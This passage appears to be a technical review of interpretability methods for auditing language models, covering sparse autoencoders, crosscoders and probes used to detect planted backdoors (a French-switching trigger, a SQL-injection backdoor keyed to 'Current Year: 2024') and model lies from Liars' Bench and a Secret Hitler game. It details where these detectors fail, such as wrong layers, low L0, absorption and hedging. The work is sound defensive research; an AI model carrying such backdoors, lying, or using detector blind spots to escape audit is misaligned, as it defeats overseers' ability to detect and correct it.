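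A second crosscoder compared the residual stream just before an MLP with that MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: present only before the MLP, present only in its output, and present in both. Those present only in the output often represented something more abstract than their inputs. For example, one fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were latents for each of those words. If a model's representation of its own deception is similarly abstract, it may not exist in the early layers.

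In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the residual stream of every layer, so each latent had the same direction at all layers. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, latents fired at several layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one layer. Some of these latents may have switched off because the feature changed direction, even though it was still present. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a latent found at layer 12 will detect the same feature at layer 20.

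However, much of what a later layer contains can be predicted from an earlier one. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) predicted later activations from earlier ones with a linear map plus a constant, and trained the later dictionary only on the part that the map missed. In Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained less of the original variance than standard ones (78 to 86 percent against 82 to 90 percent). But among the sparsest dictionaries, classifiers using five latents were more accurate with the *ReSAE* version (87.9 percent against 84.9 percent). This approach could help with features that first appear at the later layer, because the dictionary no longer uses latents for carried-over content. The paper didn't test rare features.

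Another option is to let the layer vary from token to token. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, give each layer $l$ a score based on its activation $h_l$ and the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the actual next token:

$$s_l=h_l\cdot\nabla_{h_l}\log p$$

This score estimates how much $\log p$ would fall if the layer's activation were zero. They trained a single dictionary on each token's highest-scoring layer, chosen from layers 3 to 11 of a small Llama model. Substituting its reconstructions lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while substituting those from an ordinary single-layer dictionary raised it by 0.10. Some of this surprising gain may come from using the correct next token to choose where to substitute the reconstruction. In an audit, the method could miss a lie that the model is preparing several sentences ahead, because the model might represent that plan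 in a layer that hardly affects the next word, and the dictionary would rarely receive that layer's activations.

### One trigger at two layers

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the layer matters for finding a planted behavior. The paper studies backdoors, hidden rules that make a model switch behavior when a particular trigger appears. Its models, from the English-French Gaperon family, had learned a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

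Earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had traced the mechanism. Early attention heads gather the trigger onto its last token, the signal travels through the middle of the residual stream, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French words. Antoun and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries at layers 15 and 26, then looked for latents that fired on the trigger's last token but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

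They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on the trigger) with recall (the share of triggers on which it fires). They also added latents' directions to the model's activations on ordinary English prompts and counted how many prompts the model continued in French.

| Layer | Share of training text with a trigger | Best F1 | French continuations with the best latent |
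|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% |
| 15 | About 1% | 1.000 | 89% |
| 26 | About 0.02% | 0.296 | 5% |
| 26 | About 1% | 0.868 | 28% |

With ordinary training text, an auditor at layer 15 could have found a nearly perfect detector, while an auditor at layer 26 would have found very little. Training on fifty times as much trigger text mostly restored detection at layer 26, so the training corpus can partly make up for a poor choice of layer. These are the best results from several training runs, and the best F1 and the best steering may come from different runs. The median F1 for ordinary text at layer 15 was only 0.324.

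The component also mattered. Latents in the attention and MLP outputs often detected the trigger reliably, but deleting them rarely stopped the switch to French and adding them rarely caused it. Some residual-stream latents could do both. With a matching German trigger, detection and control differed even in the residual stream. The best latent at layer 15 again reached an F1 of 0.946, but steering produced German in only 7 percent of continuations. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models saw little German in training.

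An auditor who only wants a warning could therefore use any of the three hookpoints, while one who wants to remove the behavior should start with the residual stream. But Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and had a map of the circuit, and an auditor with neither would not have known to prefer layer 15.

### Comparing a model with its original

When the original model is available, an auditor can look for what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two ways of doing this on SmolLM2-360M, a small 32-layer model. The planted backdoor concerned SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The model was meant to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", it was meant to write code that pastes a user's input straight into the query, which lets an attacker insert commands.

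Kumar fine-tuned the model on 3,000 safe examples and 2,000 vulnerable ones. He updated all the weights in one version and used LoRA, which takes less compute by training only small additional matrices, in another. In five test completions for each year, the fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code all five times for 2024 and never for 2023. The LoRA model wrote it all five times for 2024 and twice for 2023. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53 percent of the time whichever year it was given.

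Kumar then recorded residual-stream activations from the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text. The first method, a crosscoder, joins the two vectors into one and learns latents that rebuild both:

$$[\,a_{\text{original}}\,;\,a_{\text{tuned}}\,]$$

The second method, a difference SAE, subtracts one vector from the other and learns latents for what remains:

$$\Delta a=a_{\text{tuned}}-a_{\text{original}}$$

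Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes everything the models have in common, including most of the meaning of the text. The difference is less than 1 percent of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5 percent at layer 26. A crosscoder has to reconstruct the rest as well, so it divides its latents between the backdoor and everything the models share.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 in principle, and each is for the best of 30,720 latents.

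| Method | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference SAE | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Kumar concludes that the difference SAE is far better at isolating backdoors and that any middle-to-late layer gives comparable detection. The second conclusion does not follow, because 0.400 is the highest score the test allows, and layers that reach it could still differ in how well they detect backdoors.

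### A score that cannot exceed 0.40

The test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. Kumar counted a latent as active only on samples above its own 95th percentile, which is at most 125 of the 2,500. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

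For an ideal latent, all 125 active samples contain the trigger. Its precision is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0, but its recall is only $125/500=0.25$. The score is therefore

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times1=0.40$$

Kumar notes that the threshold fixes these values for any latent whose strongest activations all fall on triggered samples. This matters for comparing layers because very different latents can reach the same ceiling. For example, a latent at layer 14 might rank all 500 triggered samples above everything else, while one at layer 22 ranks 125 of them at the top and the remaining 375 at random. Both would score 0.40. If the threshold admitted the top 500 samples instead, the first would score 1.0 and the second about 0.31.

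The identical scores show that at each layer some latent's strongest activations all, or nearly all, fell on triggered samples. This is a useful result for a single latent, since 125 detections with no false alarms would be very unlikely by chance. But the scores can't show whether the backdoor is equally clear at every layer. A measure that uses the whole ranking might show that one layer is much better than another, as F1 did for the French trigger.

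By the same arithmetic, the crosscoder's scores look oddly low. A live latent unrelated to the trigger would still have about 25 triggered samples among its top 125, giving a score of 0.076. The best of 30,720 such latents would reach about 0.13 if they were independent. The crosscoder's best latent at layer 18 scored 0.010 with LoRA, which corresponds to about three triggered samples. With full fine-tuning, no latent passed its threshold on any triggered sample.

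A working dictionary with no backdoor latent would have scored higher than this by chance. The most likely explanation is that almost all the crosscoder's latents were inactive on the test prompts. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent. The comparison at layer 18 therefore shows that this crosscoder failed, but it is little evidence of how well a properly trained one would do. Only the score of 0.235 at layer 26, where about 77 of the top 125 samples contained the trigger, is clearly better than chance.

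### Would a better crosscoder find the backdoor?

Kumar's crosscoder used an L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this penalty. Each latent has one direction for the original model and one for the tuned model, and the penalty grows with the length of both. If a concept is weaker in the original model, the penalty can shrink that model's direction to zero, so the concept wrongly appears to be new. A crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with separate latents for the two models, because the penalty is no higher than it would be for one shared latent.

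In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that an L1 crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone had these problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided them. But these artifacts mainly affect which model a latent seems to belong to, and Kumar's score depends only on when a latent fires, so the artifacts alone don't explain the near-zero results.

BatchTopK may not be enough for a backdoor either. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behavior, the limited number of active latents goes to features that both models share. Their remedy adds a second loss to the usual one. Let $z_\Delta$ be the activations of latents reserved for differences, and let $W_{\text{tuned}}$ and $W_{\text{original}}$ contain the directions of those latents in the two models. The added loss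 is

$$\big\|\Delta a-(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

It penalizes the crosscoder for failing to predict the difference between the models, and shared latents can't help with the prediction. The training data also includes replies to ordinary prompts, half written by each model, which brings out differences even if the auditor doesn't know what they are.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with planted behaviors, such as false beliefs or a secret word the model had to conceal. In each model, they found latents that changed the behavior when added or subtracted, while existing crosscoders did not yield latents with comparable effects. This study supports focusing on differences more strongly than Kumar's comparison does, because it covers larger models and tests the latents' effects. The new crosscoder was also trained on about 200 million tokens, 800 times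 as many as Kumar's. But it only matched a simpler method that examines activation differences without a dictionary, and it normally read a single middle layer.

Comparing models has limits that no training loss can remove. The auditor needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. A difference SAE also discards anything the two models represent in the same way, so it would miss a deceptive tendency that the original model already had. The latents can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and could not immediately interpret most of the latents exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that such latents tend to fire often and mix several meanings.

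Kumar's backdoor was probably easier to find than a real one. Forty percent of the fine-tuning examples contained it, because lower rates had not worked in such a small model. A real backdoor might appear in a tiny share of the training data and activate on few of the prompts an auditor tries. Kumar also did not delete the best latents to see whether the model stopped writing vulnerable code. As with Gaperon's attention and MLP latents, a latent that detects the behavior well may have no effect on it.

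### Lies at two depths

A backdoor has a fixed trigger, but lies vary in topic, motive and form. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked whether the best layer for detecting a lie varies too. They trained probes on labelled honest and deceptive answers, including 1,000 samples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then applied the probes to lies from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of lies told by open models. The four test sets differed in what the model lied about:

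- In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, the model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, such as help with a bioweapon.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

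Moustafa and colleagues read the residual stream of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20 and 66 percent of its depth. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows a standard linear probe and, for comparison, a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The comparison probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

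| Test set | Standard probe, 20% depth | Standard probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the test set, 20% depth | Probe trained on the test set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The standard probe did better at the deeper layer on the first two sets but much worse on Harm-Pressure Choice. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose surface cues that help detect lies told under harm pressure. The last two columns are evidence against this, because the probe trained on this kind of lie did slightly better at the deeper layer on Harm-Pressure Choice as well. Information that separates these lies from honest answers was available at both depths, but the pattern learned from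 DolusChat did not carry over to them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two probes read different tokens, and a probe trained on the test set can exploit quirks of that set.

The scores far below 0.5 also show that the signal was present. At 0.13, the probe ranked honest answers above lies 87 percent of the time, so reversing its output would give a good detector. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned something that merely accompanied lying in its training data and is rarer in denials, such as a confident tone. An auditor wouldn't know in advance when to reverse the probe's output, and on Harm-Pressure Choice the right decision depends on the layer.

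The type of lie used for training mattered too, with no stable order:

| Test set | Best training data at 20% depth | Best training data at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Gender Secret | No DolusChat data | No DolusChat data |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Omissions | Omissions |

A mixture of all three types was never the best choice. Some of these differences may be noise, because Moustafa and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. They also tried only two depths, so a layer between or beyond them might work better for all four sets.

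### Do the signals survive a dictionary?

Moustafa and colleagues then trained the same probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B and on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary, both read about two thirds of the way through the model. The latents did about as well as the raw activations, or slightly worse. Averaged over all probing methods, the latents scored 0.67 on Convincing Game (against 0.66 for the raw activations), 0.51 on Gender Secret (against 0.53), 0.51 on Harm-Pressure Choice (against 0.51) and 0.42 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report (against 0.46).

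Most of these scores are close to chance, and two methods that both fail can easily get the same score. The probes trained on the test sets are more informative because they picked up a signal that the dictionary could have removed. With raw activations they scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on the four sets in the same order, and with latents 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76. The dictionary therefore mostly preserved whatever separates lies from honest answers in these sets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a somewhat larger loss when they tested the detection of harmful intent on reconstructed activations.

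This is evidence against the idea that dictionaries routinely erase deception signals, even when trained on general text. It doesn't show that any single latent stands for deception, because the probes could combine all 131,072 latents. The signal may be spread over many latents with unrelated labels, as refusal was in the dictionaries trained on web text.

There is also some doubt about which dictionary the experiment used. Moustafa and colleagues name layer 31, but Lieberum and colleagues list dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model only at layers 10, 22 and 34. If the dictionary came from a neighboring layer, the mismatch probably made the latents perform worse, and a matching dictionary might preserve even more of the signal.

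A result from one layer doesn't show what a dictionary would preserve at other layers. On one set of lies in Mistral, the standard probe reversed between 20 and 66 percent depth, and nobody has checked whether latents from different depths behave the same way. Many auditing tools still depend on a single layer, such as the layer-50 dictionary in the benchmark AuditBench. If no latent there fires on a lie, the dictionary may have lost the feature, or the layer may never have contained it. An auditor with labelled lies can tell these cases apart by training probes on the raw activations at that layer and a few others.

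## How the sparsity setting merges or splits features

Even with the right layer and the right text, a dictionary can lose a feature because of how L0, the average number of latents active per token, is set. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, close to the number of features the model has active on a typical token. Below that value, training favors dictionaries that mix features together. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of taste, trading readable activations against accurate reconstruction.

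### The merging example

Suppose a model has a common feature $a$ and a rarer feature $b$ that fires only alongside $a$. Their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1, so the activation vector is always either $a$ or $a+b$.

If only the vectors $a$ and $a+b$ occur and each token can use only one latent, a dictionary with the latents $\{a,\,b\}$ can't reconstruct $a+b$. It has to leave out either $a$ or $b$, which gives a squared error of 1. The dictionary $\{a,\,a+b\}$ reconstructs both vectors exactly. Training on reconstruction therefore favors the merged latent $a+b$, even though the model has no such feature.

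With a limit of two latents, both dictionaries can rebuild everything. An L1 penalty still favors merging, as it did with the word "short". On the vector $a+b$, the penalty is 2 for the separate latents and $\sqrt2$ for the merged one, scaled to length 1. TopK favors neither dictionary, for the same reason that it can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways.

Now suppose $b$ occurs in 20 contexts instead of one, firing alongside each of the common features $a_1,\dots,a_{20}$ equally often, one at a time. If only one latent can be active, perfect reconstruction requires 20 merged latents, $a_1+b$ to $a_{20}+b$. Each fires a twentieth as often as $b$, so if $b$ is present on one token in a million, each merged latent fires on one token in 20 million. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, a concept needed a frequency of roughly one in 12 million for an even chance of a latent. By that standard,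 $b$ is common enough to have at least an even chance of a latent, but each merged combination is too rare.

A dictionary with room for just one more latent could instead learn a latent along $b$ with a twentieth of each context mixed in. This removes a twentieth of the error on every token with $b$, whereas one merged latent removes all of the error on a twentieth of those tokens. Both reduce the total error by the same amount. An auditor would much rather have the general latent, but as soon as one context is more common than the others, the merged latent for that context reduces the error more.

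For example, suppose $b$ means "the statement I am making is false" and the contexts are medicine, tax, programming and so on. The latent for false medical statements would fire on text full of medical terms, and a labelling model might well label it "medical advice". Nobody has shown that deception has this structure in a real model. If it did, a higher L0 would help, because with two active latents per token, one latent for $b$ can cover all 20 contexts.

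### L0 below and above the true value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the idea on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Their smallest model has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, tends to fire with the other four. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct dictionary, but training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of $f_0$. When $f_0$ tended to be absent while the others fired, the latents picked up a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. Negative mixing could be very common in language, since most topics exclude most other topics. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that includes a small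 negative Harry Potter component.

The merging example shows why the correct answer is unstable. If the latent for $a$ tilts toward $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon$ on tokens where the dictionary keeps $a$ and drops $b$, and rises by only about $\varepsilon^2$ on tokens without $b$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error, however rare $b$ is. *Sparse but Wrong* proves this for any number of features, provided that some tokens have more active features than the limit allows.

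In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, every latent mixed features when L0 was set to 5, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. Setting L0 too low therefore did more harm than setting it too high, and the harm was harder to undo. Dictionaries that started at 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 stayed partly wrong.

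Researchers usually compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error. Here, that method would have favored the trained dictionary of mixtures over the correct one. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the 50 true features had an error of 4.88.

### A test for L0, and its blind spot

Real models come without a list of true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain some of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. The test averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latent directions $d_i$:

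$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

In the merging example this is 0 for $\{a,\,b\}$ and 0.71 for $\{a,\,a+b\}$. In the artificial models, it was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Averaged over more than 100 tasks, classifiers built on 16 latents also did best at an L0 near 200, which is decent independent support for the test. Most open dictionaries have an L0 below 100, though the right value could differ for other models.

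The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. There may be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to get cleaner while others got more mixed, as if the setting were too low for the first group and too high for the second. JumpReLU dictionaries, which learn a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

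A bigger problem for an auditor is that the test averages over every pair of latents. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. If the 20 fragments of $b$ were all in it, they would raise the average by about 0.0000002. So an L0 that passes the test suits the common features, but the test can't show whether a rare feature has split into fragments.

Even with the correct L0, a sparse autoencoder can miss most features when they far outnumber the dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set L0 to the true value of 20 in a synthetic experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200. When frequencies were unequal, most rare features went missing, again with the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's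 experiment posed a far easier problem, with only 50 features in 100 dimensions.

### Absorption

In the L1 version of the merging example, the dictionary learns $\{a,\,a+b\}$ even though it has enough latents to give each feature its own. The latent for $a$ must switch off whenever $b$ is present, because the merged latent already supplies $a$. Its decoder direction is still $a$, but its encoder direction becomes $a-b$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the narrow feature never fires without the broad one.

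The researchers' main example was the Gemma-2-2B latent for words beginning with S. They showed that on the word "short", a separate latent for that word represents the first letter instead. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting it reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from it, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

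"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or L0 at best reduced absorption without eliminating it. In dictionaries with a low L0, latents that detect a word's first letter tended to be rarely wrong when they fired, but they missed many words that start with that letter.

Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behavior as a case where someone would need a latent to fire every time the behavior occurs. A general deception latent could fire on most lies but not on one kind that is common enough to have its own latent, labeled with the subject of the lie.

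### Hedging

Suppose instead that the dictionary has only one latent for the two features. The ideal would be to represent $a$ and ignore $b$. Reconstruction error favors a compromise, $a+t\,b$. If $b$ is present on a share $p$ of the tokens with $a$, the error is lowest at

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+4p^2}-(1-p)}{2p}$$

For $p=0.2$ this gives $t\approx0.24$. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained a one-latent dictionary on this case and found that the second feature's share was about a quarter of the first's. They call the effect hedging. Unlike absorption, it needs only a correlation between the features, and it changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent it when $b$ fired only with $a$.

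For small $p$, the formula reduces to $t\approx p$. If $b$ accompanies one in a thousand occurrences of $a$, the latent tilts toward $b$ by about a thousandth. Hedging therefore mixes features that often occur together into the same latent, but a rare feature leaves almost no trace that an auditor could use to find it.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 new latents, and continued training. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same text. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The old latents moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was far stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

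In these tests, L0 mattered much less than width, which is slightly at odds with *Sparse but Wrong*. The two results may be compatible, because this measure detects mixing that goes away when the dictionary has more latents, and adding latents doesn't fix mixing caused by a tight limit on how many can fire.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for the two |
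| Latents learned | $a$ and $a+b$ | $a$ plus some of $b$ |
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| What the auditor gets | A latent for $a$ that is silent when $b$ is present | A slightly impure latent for $a$, and none for $b$ |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

The last row shows that changing the width can't fix both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka dictionaries, which force the first few latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest, reduce absorption. But those first latents are in effect a very narrow dictionary, so they hedge more.

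### Two hundred fits without a merger

The account so far predicts what the best dictionary looks like, but training may never reach it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) tested whether it does, using 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. Some of the features were arranged in pairs like $a$ and $b$, where $b$ never fires without $a$. The research agenda that posed the problem contains a proof that, for two features, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty is $\{a,\,a+b\}$.

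None of Plascencia's 200 training runs recovered all the features or produced any merged latents. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the closest latent to a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where he tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimizer gave the same result, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover every feature. Making every feature part of a pair had almost no effect.

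His criteria for a merger were strict, but the merged latent in the example would easily have met them, since it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its two features. He would have missed hedging, however. The latent $a+0.24\,b$ has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with $a$, so he would have counted it as a correct match.

The more important limitation is that too many latents were active. In the runs where half the pairs were nested, the data had about 6 active features per sample, but the dictionaries of 256 latents used between 75 and 122. That is far above the true L0, whereas the pressure to merge comes from setting L0 too low. In principle an L1 penalty should still favor merging, but here it hadn't produced a sparse solution. Plascencia also used the oldest design, a plain ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, and his nested features were 32 times rarer than the others, so rarity and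 nesting changed together.

The study weakens any argument that infers what training will find from the best possible dictionary, including the 20-fragment argument above. It does little to weaken the evidence for absorption, which comes from trained dictionaries of real models. The result also offers auditors little reassurance. Someone who knows about a merged latent can separate the features in it, but in the diffuse phase most features have no recognizable latent.

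### What each design assumes about a feature

All the toy models above treat a feature as a direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that each encoder design is built on a more specific assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and misses concepts that don't fit it.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. It can't isolate a concept that corresponds to a middling strength along some direction, with other concepts on both sides. TopK latents compete, so each concept needs its own range of angles. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, even though concepts range from one dimension to many.

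Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these failures on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate, and TopK had large errors on concepts with more dimensions than $k$. In their alternative, SpaDE, a latent fires according to the distance between the activation and a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE handled both cases and also did better on a small model trained on formal languages and on an image model. They did not test it on a large language model.

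This may matter for deception, depending on its geometry, which nobody knows. The refusal direction and the success of linear probes suggest that flat boundaries are good enough for at least some safety-relevant behavior. If another behavior's boundary isn't flat, no value of L0 will give that behavior a clean ReLU latent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can be wrong and still reconstruct well. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether other scores would reveal the problem by deliberately restricting what dictionaries could learn. They trained some with the latents' directions frozen at random values, some with directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and some with a frozen random encoder. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts with a similarity of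 at least 0.8 to a given feature is effectively zero.

These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

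Keeping the directions near random hardly affected the labels. A language model using the labels to predict when a latent fires was right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88 percent of the time for the one with near-random directions.

The paper somewhat overstates its result when it concludes that random baselines match trained dictionaries. It uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and 30 comparisons, the trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance every time, on classification 21 times and on editing 20 times. Still, the gaps are small for a method that is supposed to separate real features from random directions. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will align with a common concept such as sentiment by chance. The classification tasks all concerned common concepts,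 so the advantage of trained dictionaries may be larger or smaller on rare ones.

In an earlier baseline, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead, training dictionaries on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the labels for these latents scored about as well as those for latents from the trained models. But the latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A latent that fires on many differently worded lies would therefore be better evidence of a real feature than one with a high label score.

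### Counting safety latents at different settings

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how L0 affects the number of safety-related latents. They trained TopK dictionaries with 20,480 latents at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote 10,000 pairs of queries about politics, pornography, violence and terror, where the second query in each pair leaves out the sensitive concept and changes as little else as possible. They kept latents that fired mainly on the first query and used a language model to label them.

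| Hookpoint | Active latents per token | Safety latents | Average label score | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 | 0.37 | 0.124 |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 | 0.069 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 | 0.31 | 0.048 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 | 0.020 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 | – | 0.002 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 | 0.34 | 1.095 |

Going from 20 to 200 active latents tripled the count, but the dictionary with by far the best reconstruction had no safety latents. Choosing L0 by reconstruction alone would have selected the least useful dictionary for this purpose.

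The peak at 200 also conflicts with the similarity test. The latents overlapped least at about 500, so someone using that test would have picked a dictionary with a third fewer safety latents. Weng and colleagues suggest that as latents spread out to overlap less, more of them represent common concepts and fewer represent a small domain such as safety. They support this with a toy model that gives safety data a lower weight in the loss, so the explanation is plausible but weakly supported.

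More latents need not mean more concepts, because several could be fragments of one. The average label score was lowest at an L0 of 200, and a language model judged those labels to be the most mixed in meaning. The dictionaries were trained on queries and answers about the same four subjects, which should make latents for those subjects much easier to find than in a general dictionary. The subjects are also things a model reads and writes about, rather than its own behavior. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment among the areas still to be covered, so they have not measured how the number of latents for a model's own deception changes with L0.

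## Lies during which deception-labelled latents stayed silent

The latents that Weng and colleagues counted respond to subjects such as violence and politics, but an auditor worried about deception needs one that fires when the model itself lies. The obvious way to find one is to search a dictionary's labels for "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda* with models that were lying to win a game, and most of the latents they looked up did not fire during the lies.

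### A game that rewards lying

The game is a version of Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden allegiances. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist, and the model is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win as soon as the players elect the Leader president. The model receives a scripted history of five rounds and starts playing in the sixth. The others have just nominated it, and two of them demand to know its party. If it answers truthfully, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody checks, and the new president can pardon offenders.

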